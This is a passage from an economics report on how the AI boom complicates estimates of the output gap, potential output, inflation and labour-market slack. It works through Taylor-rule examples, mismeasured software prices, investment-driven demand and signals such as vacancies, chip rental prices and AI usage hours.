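Other ways of using benchmarks show much slower improvement. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) compared successive models from three companies between November 2025 and March 2026. Across 117 comparisons, scores improved by an average of 39.4 percent in four months, or a factor of about 2.7 a year. This factor measures the rise in scores, whereas Korinek and McKelvey's factor of 16 measures the fall in the price of a score that earlier models had already reached. Neither measures what the improvement was worth to anyone.

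Prices per token are a poor guide unless they are adjusted for quality. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that a more capable model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens for a task.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement passed into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which they call an upper bound. The result depends heavily on the prices used to value the extra output. AI computing was about 0.3 percent of US GDP in 2024. By a rough calculation, its growth of 2,271 percent adds about 7 points to GDP at 2024 prices but about 0.7 points at 2025 prices, which were much lower. BEA's method, a geometric average of the two growth rates, gives about 3.8 points.

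The 2024 prices overstate the value of the extra output, because people who once paid for AI only when it was very useful now also use it for trivial things. Conversable Economist likewise argues that, beyond some point, users may value extra speed and power less and less. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people use powerful models for simple tasks. At 2023 prices, for example, they value the AI sector's 2025 output, minus inputs such as electricity, at $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy, but customers would not have bought that much AI at those prices.

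The unrecorded gain so far is therefore probably far below 4 points a year. Korinek and McKelvey do not think the error is large enough yet to change headline GDP much, and they accept earlier research that found the same for the internet and computer chips. They worry more about the future, because people's limited time restricted how useful better chips and free websites could be, but it would not restrict AI that replaces workers. The price of AI services might then stop falling so fast, and growth that had barely shown up in GDP could appear abruptly.

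### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt AI also make investments that statisticians mostly do not count, such as retraining staff and redesigning procedures. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls and later rises. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) applies the idea to AI, noting that firms are diverting substantial resources to reorganisation and data systems before they see the benefits.

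Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 1 unit of output a year. For two years, 5 of them stop serving customers and reorganise the firm around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise output by 3 percent.

| Year | Workers reorganising the firm | Recorded output | Output including the reorganisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
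| 2 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5 percent in the first year and rises by 8.4 percent in the third. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as investment, at the value of the work that went into it, productivity would stay flat for two years and then rise by 3 percent.

Suppose the whole economy did this, and an authority kept its estimate of potential output at 100. The authority would report an output gap of −5 percent in the first two years and +3 percent in the third, even though every worker was busy throughout and the economy never overheated. A central bank following the Taylor rule would set interest rates 2.5 points too low and then 1.5 points too high. The real errors would be much smaller because firms adopt AI at different times and few of them reassign a twentieth of their staff. But low recorded productivity during adoption can still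 look like slack.

### What missing output does to the gap

Unrecorded output distorts the estimated gap only if authorities omit more of it from actual output than from potential output, or the reverse. Suppose AI has raised both from 1,000 to 1,020, so the true gap is zero.

| How the AI gain is recorded | Recorded output | Estimated potential | Estimated gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
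| In potential output only | 1,000 | 1,020 | −2.0% |
| In actual output only | 1,020 | 1,000 | +2.0% |

If the gain from AI is missing from both measured output and estimated potential, the output gap hardly changes, even when the economy has some slack. With true output of 1,010 and true potential of 1,020, the gap is −0.98 percent. Leaving 20 units out of each makes it −1.0 percent. Free chatbots probably fit this case, because people can keep using them in a recession. The omission could still affect interest rates if it made trend growth look too low, since that would lower estimates of the neutral rate.

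The case in the second row is a risk for authorities that add an allowance for AI to potential output. If AI delivered exactly the 0.2 points a year that the Bank of Canada allows for, but none of it appeared in GDP, estimated potential would be 1 percent above recorded output after five years, and the Taylor rule would set the interest rate half a point too low. With Aghion and Bunel's figure of 0.68 points a year, the rate would be about 1.7 points too low. An authority that was right about how much AI adds could therefore make a larger error than one that ignored AI. In practice, the Bank of Canada's yearly revisions would gradually remove the unrecorded gain from its estimate of potential.

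The last row is the error that forecasters made in the 1990s.

### When statistics overstate inflation

Overstated inflation lowers recorded real output, and it also affects interest rates directly. Suppose inflation is truly 2 percent but the statistics put it at 2.5 percent, and output is equal to potential. The correct interest rate under the Taylor rule is 4 percent. After one year, recorded output is about 0.5 percent too low. If the estimate of potential is still correct, the rule gives

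1 + 1.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 4.5 percent

The interest rate is half a point too high at first. But the missing output accumulates, while the error in inflation stays at half a point. After three years the effects of the two errors on the rate cancel out, and after five years the output gap appears to be −2.5 percent and the rate is half a point too low. If the authority instead lowers its estimate of potential output along with recorded output, it sees no gap and sets the rate at 4.75 percent for as long as the error in inflation lasts.

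Software prices may be an example. From November 2025 to March 2026, the software category in BEA's index of US consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 73 percent, after falling by about 5 percent a year for decades. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft had raised the price of a personal subscription to its office software by 30 percent in January 2025, and that such increases enter the inflation statistics with no adjustment for the value of new AI features. Statisticians normally track the price of an identical product, and when a better version appears, they use discounts on the old one to estimate how much the improvement is worth. This method works poorly for a subscription that changes continuously.

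Barbarino, Diercks and Miran also found that BEA takes its software prices from an index that includes flash drives, although its own software category contains none. Demand from data centres has raised the price of flash memory, and the best-selling flash drives cost about 70 percent more than in November. The table shows their estimates of core inflation over the four months.

| Adjustment | Core inflation, annual rate |
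| --- | --- |
| None | 4.38% |
| Flash drives and similar items removed | 4.22% |
| Also counting a quarter of the benchmark gains as better software | 3.96% |
| Also counting half of the benchmark gains | 3.73% |

The last two rows depend on a guess about how much benchmark gains matter to people who buy software for home use. Many of the benchmarks cover law, finance or advanced mathematics, and a subscriber who ignores the new AI features is paying more for the same product. Carollo and colleagues say only that higher software prices may partly reflect AI features.

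The effect was also much smaller over twelve months, when software added only 0.1 points to core inflation. Since the Taylor rule uses inflation over four quarters, the error in the interest rate was probably no more than 0.3 points. The error would grow if software prices kept rising this fast.

### Canada's revised data

Ordinary data revisions can change the output gap more than any of these errors has so far. The Bank of Canada raised its estimate of potential output for 2025 by 1.4 percent, mainly because Statistics Canada had revised its data. Chernoff and colleagues report that GDP at the end of 2025 was 3.2 percent higher than the bank's staff had projected that April.

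If both figures applied to the same quarter, a gap that the bank had put at −1 percent would become

100 × (0.99 × 1.032 / 1.014 − 1) = +0.8 percent

Spare capacity would turn into overheating, and the Taylor rule interest rate would rise by 0.9 points. The actual change in the gap was probably different, because the 3.2 percent is for the end of the year and the 1.4 percent is for the year as a whole. The GDP figure also includes revisions to earlier years and stronger growth during 2025 than the staff had expected.

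### Proposals for better accounts

A satellite account measures one part of the economy across industries, using the same methods as GDP. BEA has one for the digital economy, which it put at 10 percent of US GDP in 2022. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, describe how to build one for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant product categories, estimate how much of each is AI, and then calculate output, employment and pay by industry.

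The main obstacle is a lack of data. BEA's tables have separate categories for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none that contains only AI products. Highfill and colleagues suggest using the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia in the meantime, because new government surveys would take many years. In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026).

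A satellite account would show how much the country spends on AI and where, which would help estimate the capital stock, but not how much more firms could produce without raising inflation. Better price indexes for AI would probably improve estimates of the output gap more, because they would improve the figures for both inflation and real output. Highfill and colleagues expect that prices could have a substantial effect on measured growth, especially for chips and servers, but say that statisticians would probably need private data to track those prices.

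The international rules for national accounts are also changing. According to Coyle and Poquiz, the 2025 System of National Accounts lists AI as a distinct type of software and recommends recording data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. They note that better AI models can make the same data more valuable, which a valuation based on cost does not reflect. Counting data as an asset will raise both recorded GDP and the capital stock, so it should have little effect on the output gap if statisticians revise past years in the same way.

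Changes to the national accounts are slow. According to Korinek and McKelvey, statisticians took decades to adopt the proposal to count research as investment. For the next few years, central banks and budget offices will have to estimate potential output mostly from the statistics they already have.

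## Does an AI boom raise demand before supply?

A data centre under construction employs builders and uses steel, cables and chips, but it produces nothing yet. Spending on it raises actual output at once, but it raises potential output only after the centre opens and its customers learn to use AI well. Rising share prices also raise demand early, because shareholders who feel richer spend more before any firm has become more productive. An AI boom can therefore bring both strong growth and a positive output gap.

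The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). If potential output was growing at CBO's 2.1 percent rate, the output gap rose by about 0.3 percentage points during the quarter. If AI had already raised potential growth to 3.4 percent, the gap did not change. Nobody can tell from GDP growth alone which of these happened.

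### How much demand AI has added

US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 percent. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) estimates that AI-related investment contributed roughly 1 percentage point to US growth in 2025. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a higher estimate for recent growth by an investment firm's chief economist. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, spending on data centres and on factories for IT equipment has reached 0.8 percent of GDP in the United States and over 1 percent in Australia.

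Much of the spending on AI goes abroad. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports subtracted about as much from US growth as AI-related investment added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Taiwanese workers make the chips that America imports from Taiwan, so buying them uses little spare capacity in America. The direct pressure on American capacity comes mostly from building data centres and power stations, which Econbrowser's calculation does not separate out.

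AI has also displaced other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of US GDP since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk. High interest rates explain part of that. But Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) cites widespread reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers, which suggests that data centres are competing with other projects for them. Declines elsewhere may not keep offsetting the growth in AI investment. The five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion now.

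Consumption probably matters more. It grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter and, at about two-thirds of US GDP, accounted for roughly 2.5 points of the 3.4 percent growth. Baker thinks stock-market gains drove the rise in consumption. AI firms went from 24 percent of US stock-market value in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025, so a large part of those gains depended on hopes for AI.

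### What falling share prices do

Those figures are from before share prices fell in autumn 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed on 5 November about 12 percent below its October record.

US households own shares worth about twice their annual disposable income. If all their shares fell by 12 percent and they cut annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by

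0.12 × 2 × 0.03 = 0.7 percent of disposable income

or about half a percent of GDP. At 1 cent per dollar, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent of GDP. The true loss is probably smaller still, since most households own a wider mix of shares than the Nasdaq. So the autumn falls may have removed some of the extra demand, but they are too small to have removed all of it.

BIS warns that a stock market crash could now reduce consumption more than in the past, because households own more shares relative to their income. A crash could also make AI companies cancel planned data centres. Existing ones would keep running, so demand would fall well before potential output did, and a positive output gap could quickly become negative. The investment booms in canals, railways and internet companies all ended in recessions.

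### Prices of chips and electricity

If AI demand is running ahead of supply, the prices of things data centres need should rise first. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Carollo and colleagues find that price increases for memory chips, other data-centre inputs and software have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

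Cingari reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that electricity prices rose 6.9 percent in the year to December 2025, compared with 2.9 percent for consumer prices overall. Goldman Sachs estimates that electricity will add 0.2 percentage points to US inflation in 2026 and 0.15 points in 2027. AI is responsible for only part of this, since Goldman expects data centres to account for about 40 percent of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years.

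Abo-Zaid (2026) also estimates that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation from 2007 to 2025. Most of that period came before the current AI boom, so the estimate is weak evidence about the boom's effect on inflation.

These price rises show shortages in particular markets, not an economy-wide shortage of capacity. Chips can be scarce worldwide while American offices and shops have spare staff. Still, central bankers take the risk seriously. In July, Williams called AI-driven demand his primary inflation concern, according to MacroMicro.

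### News shocks

People can respond to a technology long before it makes them more productive. *What Can News Shocks Tell Us About the Effects of AI?* (Görtz, Gunn and Lubik, 2025) defines a TFP news shock as information that arrives today about future TFP. Households that expect higher incomes spend some of that income now, and firms invest to prepare for the new technology.

To estimate the effects of past news shocks, Görtz and colleagues studied how ten US data series moved together from 1984 to 2019. They looked for a shock that did not affect TFP at first but explained as much as possible of its movements over the following ten years. TFP began to rise only two or three years after such a shock and peaked after about ten. GDP, consumption, investment, employment and share prices rose straight away.

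This method selects news that came true, so it is a poor guide to a boom based on false hopes. St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) uses a DSGE model to examine both cases. Households and firms learn that TFP will be much higher in four quarters. Output and inflation rise immediately while potential output stays where it was, and the central bank raises interest rates. What happens after a year depends on whether the news was right:

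- If TFP rises as expected, potential output catches up, inflation falls back towards 2 percent and the central bank can cut rates.
- If TFP does not rise, output and investment growth drop sharply. Inflation stays high because the extra capacity never arrived.

In a third simulation, the central bank keeps its interest rate constant and the productivity gain does arrive. Inflation still stays above target because higher TFP raises the neutral rate, so the unchanged interest rate stimulates the economy more and more.

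The model's four-quarter lag seems too short for AI. With a lag of two or three years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, TFP should have begun to rise in 2025, but it grew by only 0.3 percent that year on the measure the St. Louis Fed uses. Demand could therefore run ahead of supply for much longer than in the model.

### Temporary, lasting and expected gains

Musalem distinguishes between productivity gains that fade, gains that last and gains that people only expect. An expected gain, or news shock, raises demand but not supply. A gain that has already happened lowers firms' costs, which holds down prices, but it can also lead people to expect higher incomes and spend more. If the gain is temporary, the lower costs matter more and inflation falls. If faster growth persists, the extra spending can outweigh the lower costs, and inflation rises unless the central bank raises interest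 rates.

In the formula behind Broaddus's argument in the 1990s, r* = ρ + σg, the neutral rate r* depends on g, the growth that people expect from now on. Suppose σ is 1 and productivity rises by 1 percent more than usual this year.

- If people expect a tenth of the gain to fade next year, expected growth is 0.1 points lower, and so is the neutral rate.
- If they expect half of this year's extra growth to happen again next year, the neutral rate rises by 0.5 points.

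This year's productivity figures are the same in both cases. Investment adds to the effect of a lasting gain, because firms that expect new equipment to earn more will borrow more to buy it.

AI could raise the neutral rate by less than the rise in output growth suggests. The g in this formula is consumption growth, and technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption, according to the Minneapolis Fed article. If productivity in that sector grew 3 percentage points a year faster, output growth would rise by about 0.45 points and consumption growth by only 0.2.

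PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* goes further and argues that AI may lower the neutral rate for some years, because people worried about the future save more and buy safe assets. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain when interest rates fall. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about a percentage point over the past year. Baker says most commentators attribute most of the rise to AI spending, but suspects that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rate higher.

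### Why slow recognition lowers inflation

In the simulations Williams presented, when households and firms are slow to recognize that productivity is growing faster, real interest rates rise later and inflation stays low for longer. They treat each improvement as a one-time gain, so costs fall immediately while spending plans change only gradually.

Standard models predict that faster productivity growth would cause a downturn at first if people recognized it immediately. People feel richer and work less, higher real interest rates discourage investment, and output falls. Past productivity booms looked very different, which supports the assumption that people recognize faster growth slowly. When firms have to buy new equipment to use the technology, as they do with AI, slow recognition leads to a large and lasting investment boom, and real interest rates rise earlier.

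Williams's simulations and the St. Louis Fed's differ mainly in whether expectations lag behind productivity or run ahead of it. Most forecasters' expectations lagged by years in the 1990s, whereas those of investors and AI companies in 2026 are well ahead of measured productivity, so the news shock seems to describe the US economy better so far. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that if AI raised productivity by even more than investors expect, the effect on inflation would be weaker and might reverse.

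### When demand falls behind supply

AI could also leave demand too low. If machines take over work, income moves from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to the owners of capital, who save more of theirs. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of this effect (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026), workers spend all their income, and capital's share of income, J, equals the share of tasks that machines do.

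Since workers spend their whole share, owners' consumption and investment must together equal the rest of output, J × Y. Fornaro and Wolf show that if the central bank keeps the real interest rate constant, this amount does not change when firms automate. Output therefore has to fall as J rises:

new output / old output = old J / new J

In their example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43. At full employment, automation would eventually raise output by 10 percent. If the real interest rate stays constant, output instead falls to 0.40/0.43, or 93 percent, of its old level, which is 15 percent below the full-employment level.

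The estimated output gap would show only about half of this loss. Firms with weak sales do not build the extra capital that automation requires, and without it, the model's production function gives potential output only 0.6 percent above its starting level. An economist using the existing capital stock would estimate a gap of about −7.5 percent.

A central bank that keeps everyone in work avoids the slump but may get inflation. If all the automation happened at once, real wages would have to fall by about 4 percent before firms would employ everyone, because machines now do some of the workers' tasks and new capital takes time to build. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so real wages fall through higher prices instead. Once firms have built the capital, real wages end up about 4 or 5 percent higher than at the start. Until then, the economy could have fast productivity growth, a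 weak labour market and high inflation together.

The BIS report adds that a shortage of customers could eventually stop automation by making it unprofitable for firms. In that scenario, growth rises at first and later falls below its old trend of 2 percent. The neutral rate also rises and then falls below its starting level, as it does in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

In Fornaro and Wolf's account, the slump happens only if the central bank fails to cut interest rates enough, or cannot because rates are already near zero. They do not present it as the most likely outcome. Demand for labour shows some signs of weakening. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 points on average in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. But US consumption is growing at 3.8 percent, so a general shortage of demand looks like a risk for later years.

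The table compares the predictions. Strong growth and persistent inflation in the United States are consistent with an expected productivity gain that has not yet arrived, although the war in Iran has also raised energy prices.

| What is happening | Output | Prices | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary productivity gain | Rises for a while | Inflation falls | Real wages rise for a while |
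| Lasting gain, slowly recognised | Rises strongly | Inflation stays low for years | Real wages rise |
| Lasting gain, recognised at once | Falls at first as hours and investment drop, then grows faster | Little change, or higher inflation if spending outruns supply | Real wages rise |
| Expected gain that has not arrived | Rises above potential | Inflation rises | Wages rise as firms hire |
| Expected gain that never arrives | Growth drops sharply | Inflation stays high | Wage growth weakens |
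| Automation with full employment | Rises with potential | Inflation rises at first | Real wages fall, then rise |
| Automation with a constant real interest rate | Falls below potential | Inflation falls | Total pay falls as people lose jobs |

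## Which signals could show spare capacity directly?

An authority could look for spare capacity directly by counting people who want work, idle machines and firms that could fill more orders. None of these signals requires a forecast of trend productivity growth, the part of potential output that AI makes hardest to estimate. But most of them were designed for recessions, and AI can produce the same readings without any fall in demand.

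### Is a displaced worker slack?

Cyclical unemployment comes from weak demand, while structural unemployment comes from a mismatch between people and jobs, such as when vacancies are in another city or require a licence that the unemployed don't have. The natural rate of unemployment, u*, includes structural unemployment and the time people always spend between jobs, but not cyclical unemployment.

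Suppose an insurer lays off claims handlers because it has lost customers in a recession. Lower interest rates can bring back the customers and the jobs. If the insurer laid them off because AI now processes the claims, it would serve more customers by using more computing, and the handlers would have to find work elsewhere. Extra spending would create jobs in nursing or construction, but until the handlers had retrained, it would mostly push up wages in those fields.

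Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in February 2026 that in a productivity boom "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack", and that lower interest rates might not be able to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation (Cook 2026, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*). She thought education and training might suit the problem better.

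The rise in u* depends mainly on how fast the displacement happens. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade, and that only one in seven could move with little or no retraining. If the other six in seven each spent six months out of work, spread evenly over the ten years, about 470,000 more people would be unemployed at any time, or 0.3 percent of a labour force of about 170 million. If the same moves happened in three years, they would raise u* by about 0.9 percentage points while they lasted.

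The first result happens to match the Bank of Canada's downside case, in which AI raises trend unemployment by up to 0.3 percentage points. A central bank that mistook a 0.3-point rise for cyclical unemployment would estimate an output gap of −0.9 percent that did not exist, based on Okun's three-to-one ratio. Under the Taylor rule, it would then set interest rates about half a point too low.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count slack as lost capacity. Chernoff and colleagues report that one more year of weak Canadian labour-market data lowered the bank's estimates of trend employment and trend hours, which cut projected potential growth by 0.2 percentage points a year for 2026 to 2029. If low demand caused part of that weakness, the bank has made this mistake. Applying Okun's law counts all new unemployment as slack, while fitting a trend to employment gradually counts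 it as permanent. Neither method uses information about why people are out of work.

### Vacancies and the Beveridge curve

Job vacancies provide some information about spare capacity. The Beveridge curve, which relates the unemployment rate to the vacancy rate, slopes downward because firms advertise fewer jobs in a recession. When vacancies and unemployment are both high, the curve has shifted outward, and many economists take this as a sign that u* has risen.

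The curve can shift for several reasons, however. Barnichon and Figura (2010), in *What Drives Movements in the Unemployment Rate?*, separated them using monthly data on how many Americans move between work, unemployment and neither. Leaving out people who enter or leave the labour force, unemployment settles at

u = s / (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month, and f is the share of the unemployed who find one. The second share depends on vacancies:

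f = m × (v/u)^0.38

where v is the vacancy rate and m is the efficiency of matching, meaning how easily unemployed people and vacancies find each other. The exponent comes from US data for 1967 to 2009.

Suppose 1.5 percent of workers leave their jobs each month and 36 percent of the unemployed find one, which keeps unemployment at 4 percent. The vacancy rate is also 4 percent. Unemployment then rises to 5 percent. The table shows three changes that could each have caused the rise.

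| What changed | Unemployment | Vacancies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Firms advertise fewer jobs | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Matching becomes 14 percent less efficient | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Firms lay off more people, so 16 percent more workers leave jobs each month | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Vacancies distinguish the first cause from the other two. To distinguish weaker matching from layoffs, an economist needs the data on flows.

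Barnichon and Figura counted vacancies and layoffs as labour demand, and quits, ageing and movements in and out of the labour force as labour supply. Excluding changes in matching efficiency, demand accounted for 82 percent of the cyclical swings in US unemployment from 1976 to 2009. Supply accounted for virtually all of the long-run trend, mainly because the baby boomers grew older and women became more attached to the labour force. Matching efficiency usually mattered little, but its decline added about 1.5 percentage points to unemployment in the 2008–09 recession.

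Money and Banking recommends this framework as a way to separate slack from a change in the sustainable unemployment rate. It should work well if AI causes a skills mismatch, but less well if AI permanently reduces the number of people firms want to hire. Labour demand had no trend between 1976 and 2009, so economists could safely treat any fall in it as cyclical. But an employer that stops advertising junior jobs because AI does the work lowers vacancies and raises unemployment, just as a recession would.

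The order of events in the labor market could help distinguish a recession from the effects of AI. In past recessions, temporary layoffs rose first. About a quarter later, firms cut vacancies and made permanent layoffs, and quits fell a quarter after that. A fall in vacancies without a wave of layoffs looks less like a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues describe "low hiring, low firing" in several countries, as many firms wait to see what AI can do.

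They also find that the relation between vacancies and unemployment is steeper in countries that are further ahead with AI, and connect this with mismatched skills. That evidence is indirect, because a mismatch would normally shift the curve outward rather than change its slope. AI may also be distorting the vacancy data. Research cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that generative AI leads employers to post more advertisements for jobs they are less likely to fill. In the example, if a third of the advertised jobs did not exist, an ordinary fall in demand would look like a problem with matching.

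The US experience after the 2008–09 recession is a reason for caution about reading an outward shift in the Beveridge curve as mismatch. The curve shifted outward then, and many people blamed a lack of skills. Equitable Growth's *The shifting fate of the U.S. labor market* attributes the whole shift to people who had been unemployed for more than 27 weeks. Most of them seem to have been spare capacity, because unemployment later fell below 4 percent while inflation stayed close to 2 percent, although it took years of growth to employ them.

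### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

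Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

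Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this as an estimate of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The pattern weakens when they account for education, and it is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the divergence has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes high interest rates a less likely explanation.

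Money and Banking contrasts the ADP results with work by Gimbel and co-authors, who found that the economy's mix of occupations was broadly stable. Both findings can be right. If young people in exposed occupations held 3 percent of all jobs, a 19 percent shortfall in their employment would be about 0.6 percent of total employment, which ordinary changes in the mix could easily hide. Firms may also be changing what people do within their jobs, which data on occupations cannot show.

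*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, which finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. That is about 0.9 percent of the labour force, and by Okun's three-to-one ratio it could represent an output gap of −2.6 percent. But the institute calculated the missing jobs by extending the pre-pandemic trend, so the estimate has the same weakness as a trend line for GDP. Observed white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, less than half the institute's estimate, and some of that fall happened before AI could do much office work.

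The unemployment rate can also miss people whom firms never hired. A graduate who cannot get an office job may stay at university, outside the labour force, or work in a shop and count as employed. Either might take an office job if one were available, so the unemployment rate could understate the number of people available for office work. They are slack only if more spending would create such jobs.

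The headline figures for November 2026 show little slack. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* put unemployment at 4.0 percent. CBO's estimate of u* is 4.2 percent, so Okun's law implies a positive output gap of about 0.6 percent. The fall in payrolls is compatible with this because the potential labour force is hardly growing, so the economy needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026) gives a private estimate of a 38,000 gain for the same month. The difference between the two estimates is well within the usual margin of error for monthly payrolls.

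Inflation doesn't suggest much slack either. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that US inflation rose in October and that many Federal Reserve officials then signalled support for further interest rate increases. The United States may therefore have too few jobs for young office workers but no spare capacity that a central bank could safely use.

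### What firms can report

Firms know best how much more they could produce. Each month the Federal Reserve publishes capacity utilisation, which is output as a percentage of the most that plants could sustain on a realistic work schedule. The measure covers factories, mines and utilities, so it includes chip plants and power stations but leaves out offices and data centres, where most of the effects of AI should appear first.

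For services, it is better to ask firms whether they would have difficulty meeting an unexpected rise in demand, as the Bank of Canada does in its Business Outlook Survey. This question is close to the definition of slack, and the answers would reflect any unused AI capability that firms could use immediately. Also asking firms how much more they could produce within three months without raising prices would help show how much of that capability counts as potential output now.

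Adding up firms' answers can overstate the economy's spare capacity, though. Each firm assumes that it alone has more orders and can hire from its competitors, which cannot be true of all firms at once. Managers may also judge their capacity against what they consider normal, and that will change as they get used to AI.

Surveys of labour shortages help measure spare capacity because they show when many firms are competing for the same workers. During automation, the average answer is less useful than the breakdown by occupation. If half of all firms cannot find electricians and the other half have too many junior analysts, the average looks moderate.

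Unit labour costs, or pay per unit of output, are another way to judge pressure on prices without estimating potential output. They fell in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, as they might in a productivity boom. But AI can lower them without making production much cheaper. Suppose a firm with costs of 100, including 60 in wages, replaces 10 of wages with 8 of AI services and produces the same output. Its unit labour costs fall by about 17%, but its total costs fall by only 2%.

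| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | −17% |
| AI services | 0 | 8 | |
| Other costs | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | −2% |

Unit labour costs fall by 17 percent and total unit costs by 2 percent. An economist who applied Greenspan's 1990s reasoning to labour costs alone would overestimate how much AI was holding down prices. Total unit costs, which include payments for computing, are a safer guide.

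Prices and quantities are more informative together than apart. More demand usually raises both, while more supply raises the quantity sold and lowers the price. If translators using AI translated more pages at a lower price per page, that would suggest new capacity. A fall in both pages and price would probably mean that customers wanted fewer translations.

Rising prices show that demand for AI hardware has grown faster than supply, though supply has surely grown too. Aldasoro and colleagues report that both the volume and the price of trade in AI-related goods have risen. US export prices for these goods have climbed markedly in two years, while other export prices have fallen or stayed about the same.

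Money and Banking recommends collecting prices and quantities from the same transactions, because averages can mislead when the mix of sales changes. The US Census Bureau surveys AI adoption every two weeks across 1.2 million businesses, but nobody can yet link a firm's adoption to its prices, output and number of employees. With that link, economists could see whether firms that adopt AI sell more at lower prices, well before any effect appeared in GDP.

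### Computing power, electricity and AI use

The rental price of AI chips is one of the fastest signals. An older chip normally becomes cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. If its price stops falling while data centres are full, computing power is scarce. If prices fall sharply and many chips sit idle, the industry has overbuilt. A falling price alone could come from better chips or from weak demand, so authorities would also need to know how many hours the chips run, which the companies that own them rarely publish.

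Electricity use is a practical substitute for direct data on utilisation. Comparing the power that data centres draw with the amount they could draw would show roughly how much of their equipment is working. Unlike the measured capital stock, electricity use leaves out data centres still waiting for a power connection. It would not show how useful the work is, because newer chips do more with the same power, and a chip training next year's model uses electricity without serving any customers today.

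Both signals describe the capacity of one industry, whereas the share of working hours in which people use AI covers the whole economy. Money and Banking reports that a St. Louis Fed study put this share between 1.3 and 5.4 percent in late 2024, and that experts expect about 18 percent by 2030. The experts' forecasts of this share and of AI's share of electricity use vary sharply with how capable AI becomes, but their forecasts of unemployment in 2030 hardly vary. An authority that wants to know soon which path the economy is on should therefore watch AI use more closely than unemployment.

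To see what the hours figure could mean for potential output, suppose people produce 30 percent more in an hour when they use AI, and labour has a weight of 0.7 in production. If the share of hours rises to 18 percent, the gain in output since late 2024 is

between (0.18 − 0.054) × 0.30 × 0.7 = 2.6 percent

and (0.18 − 0.013) × 0.30 × 0.7 = 3.5 percent

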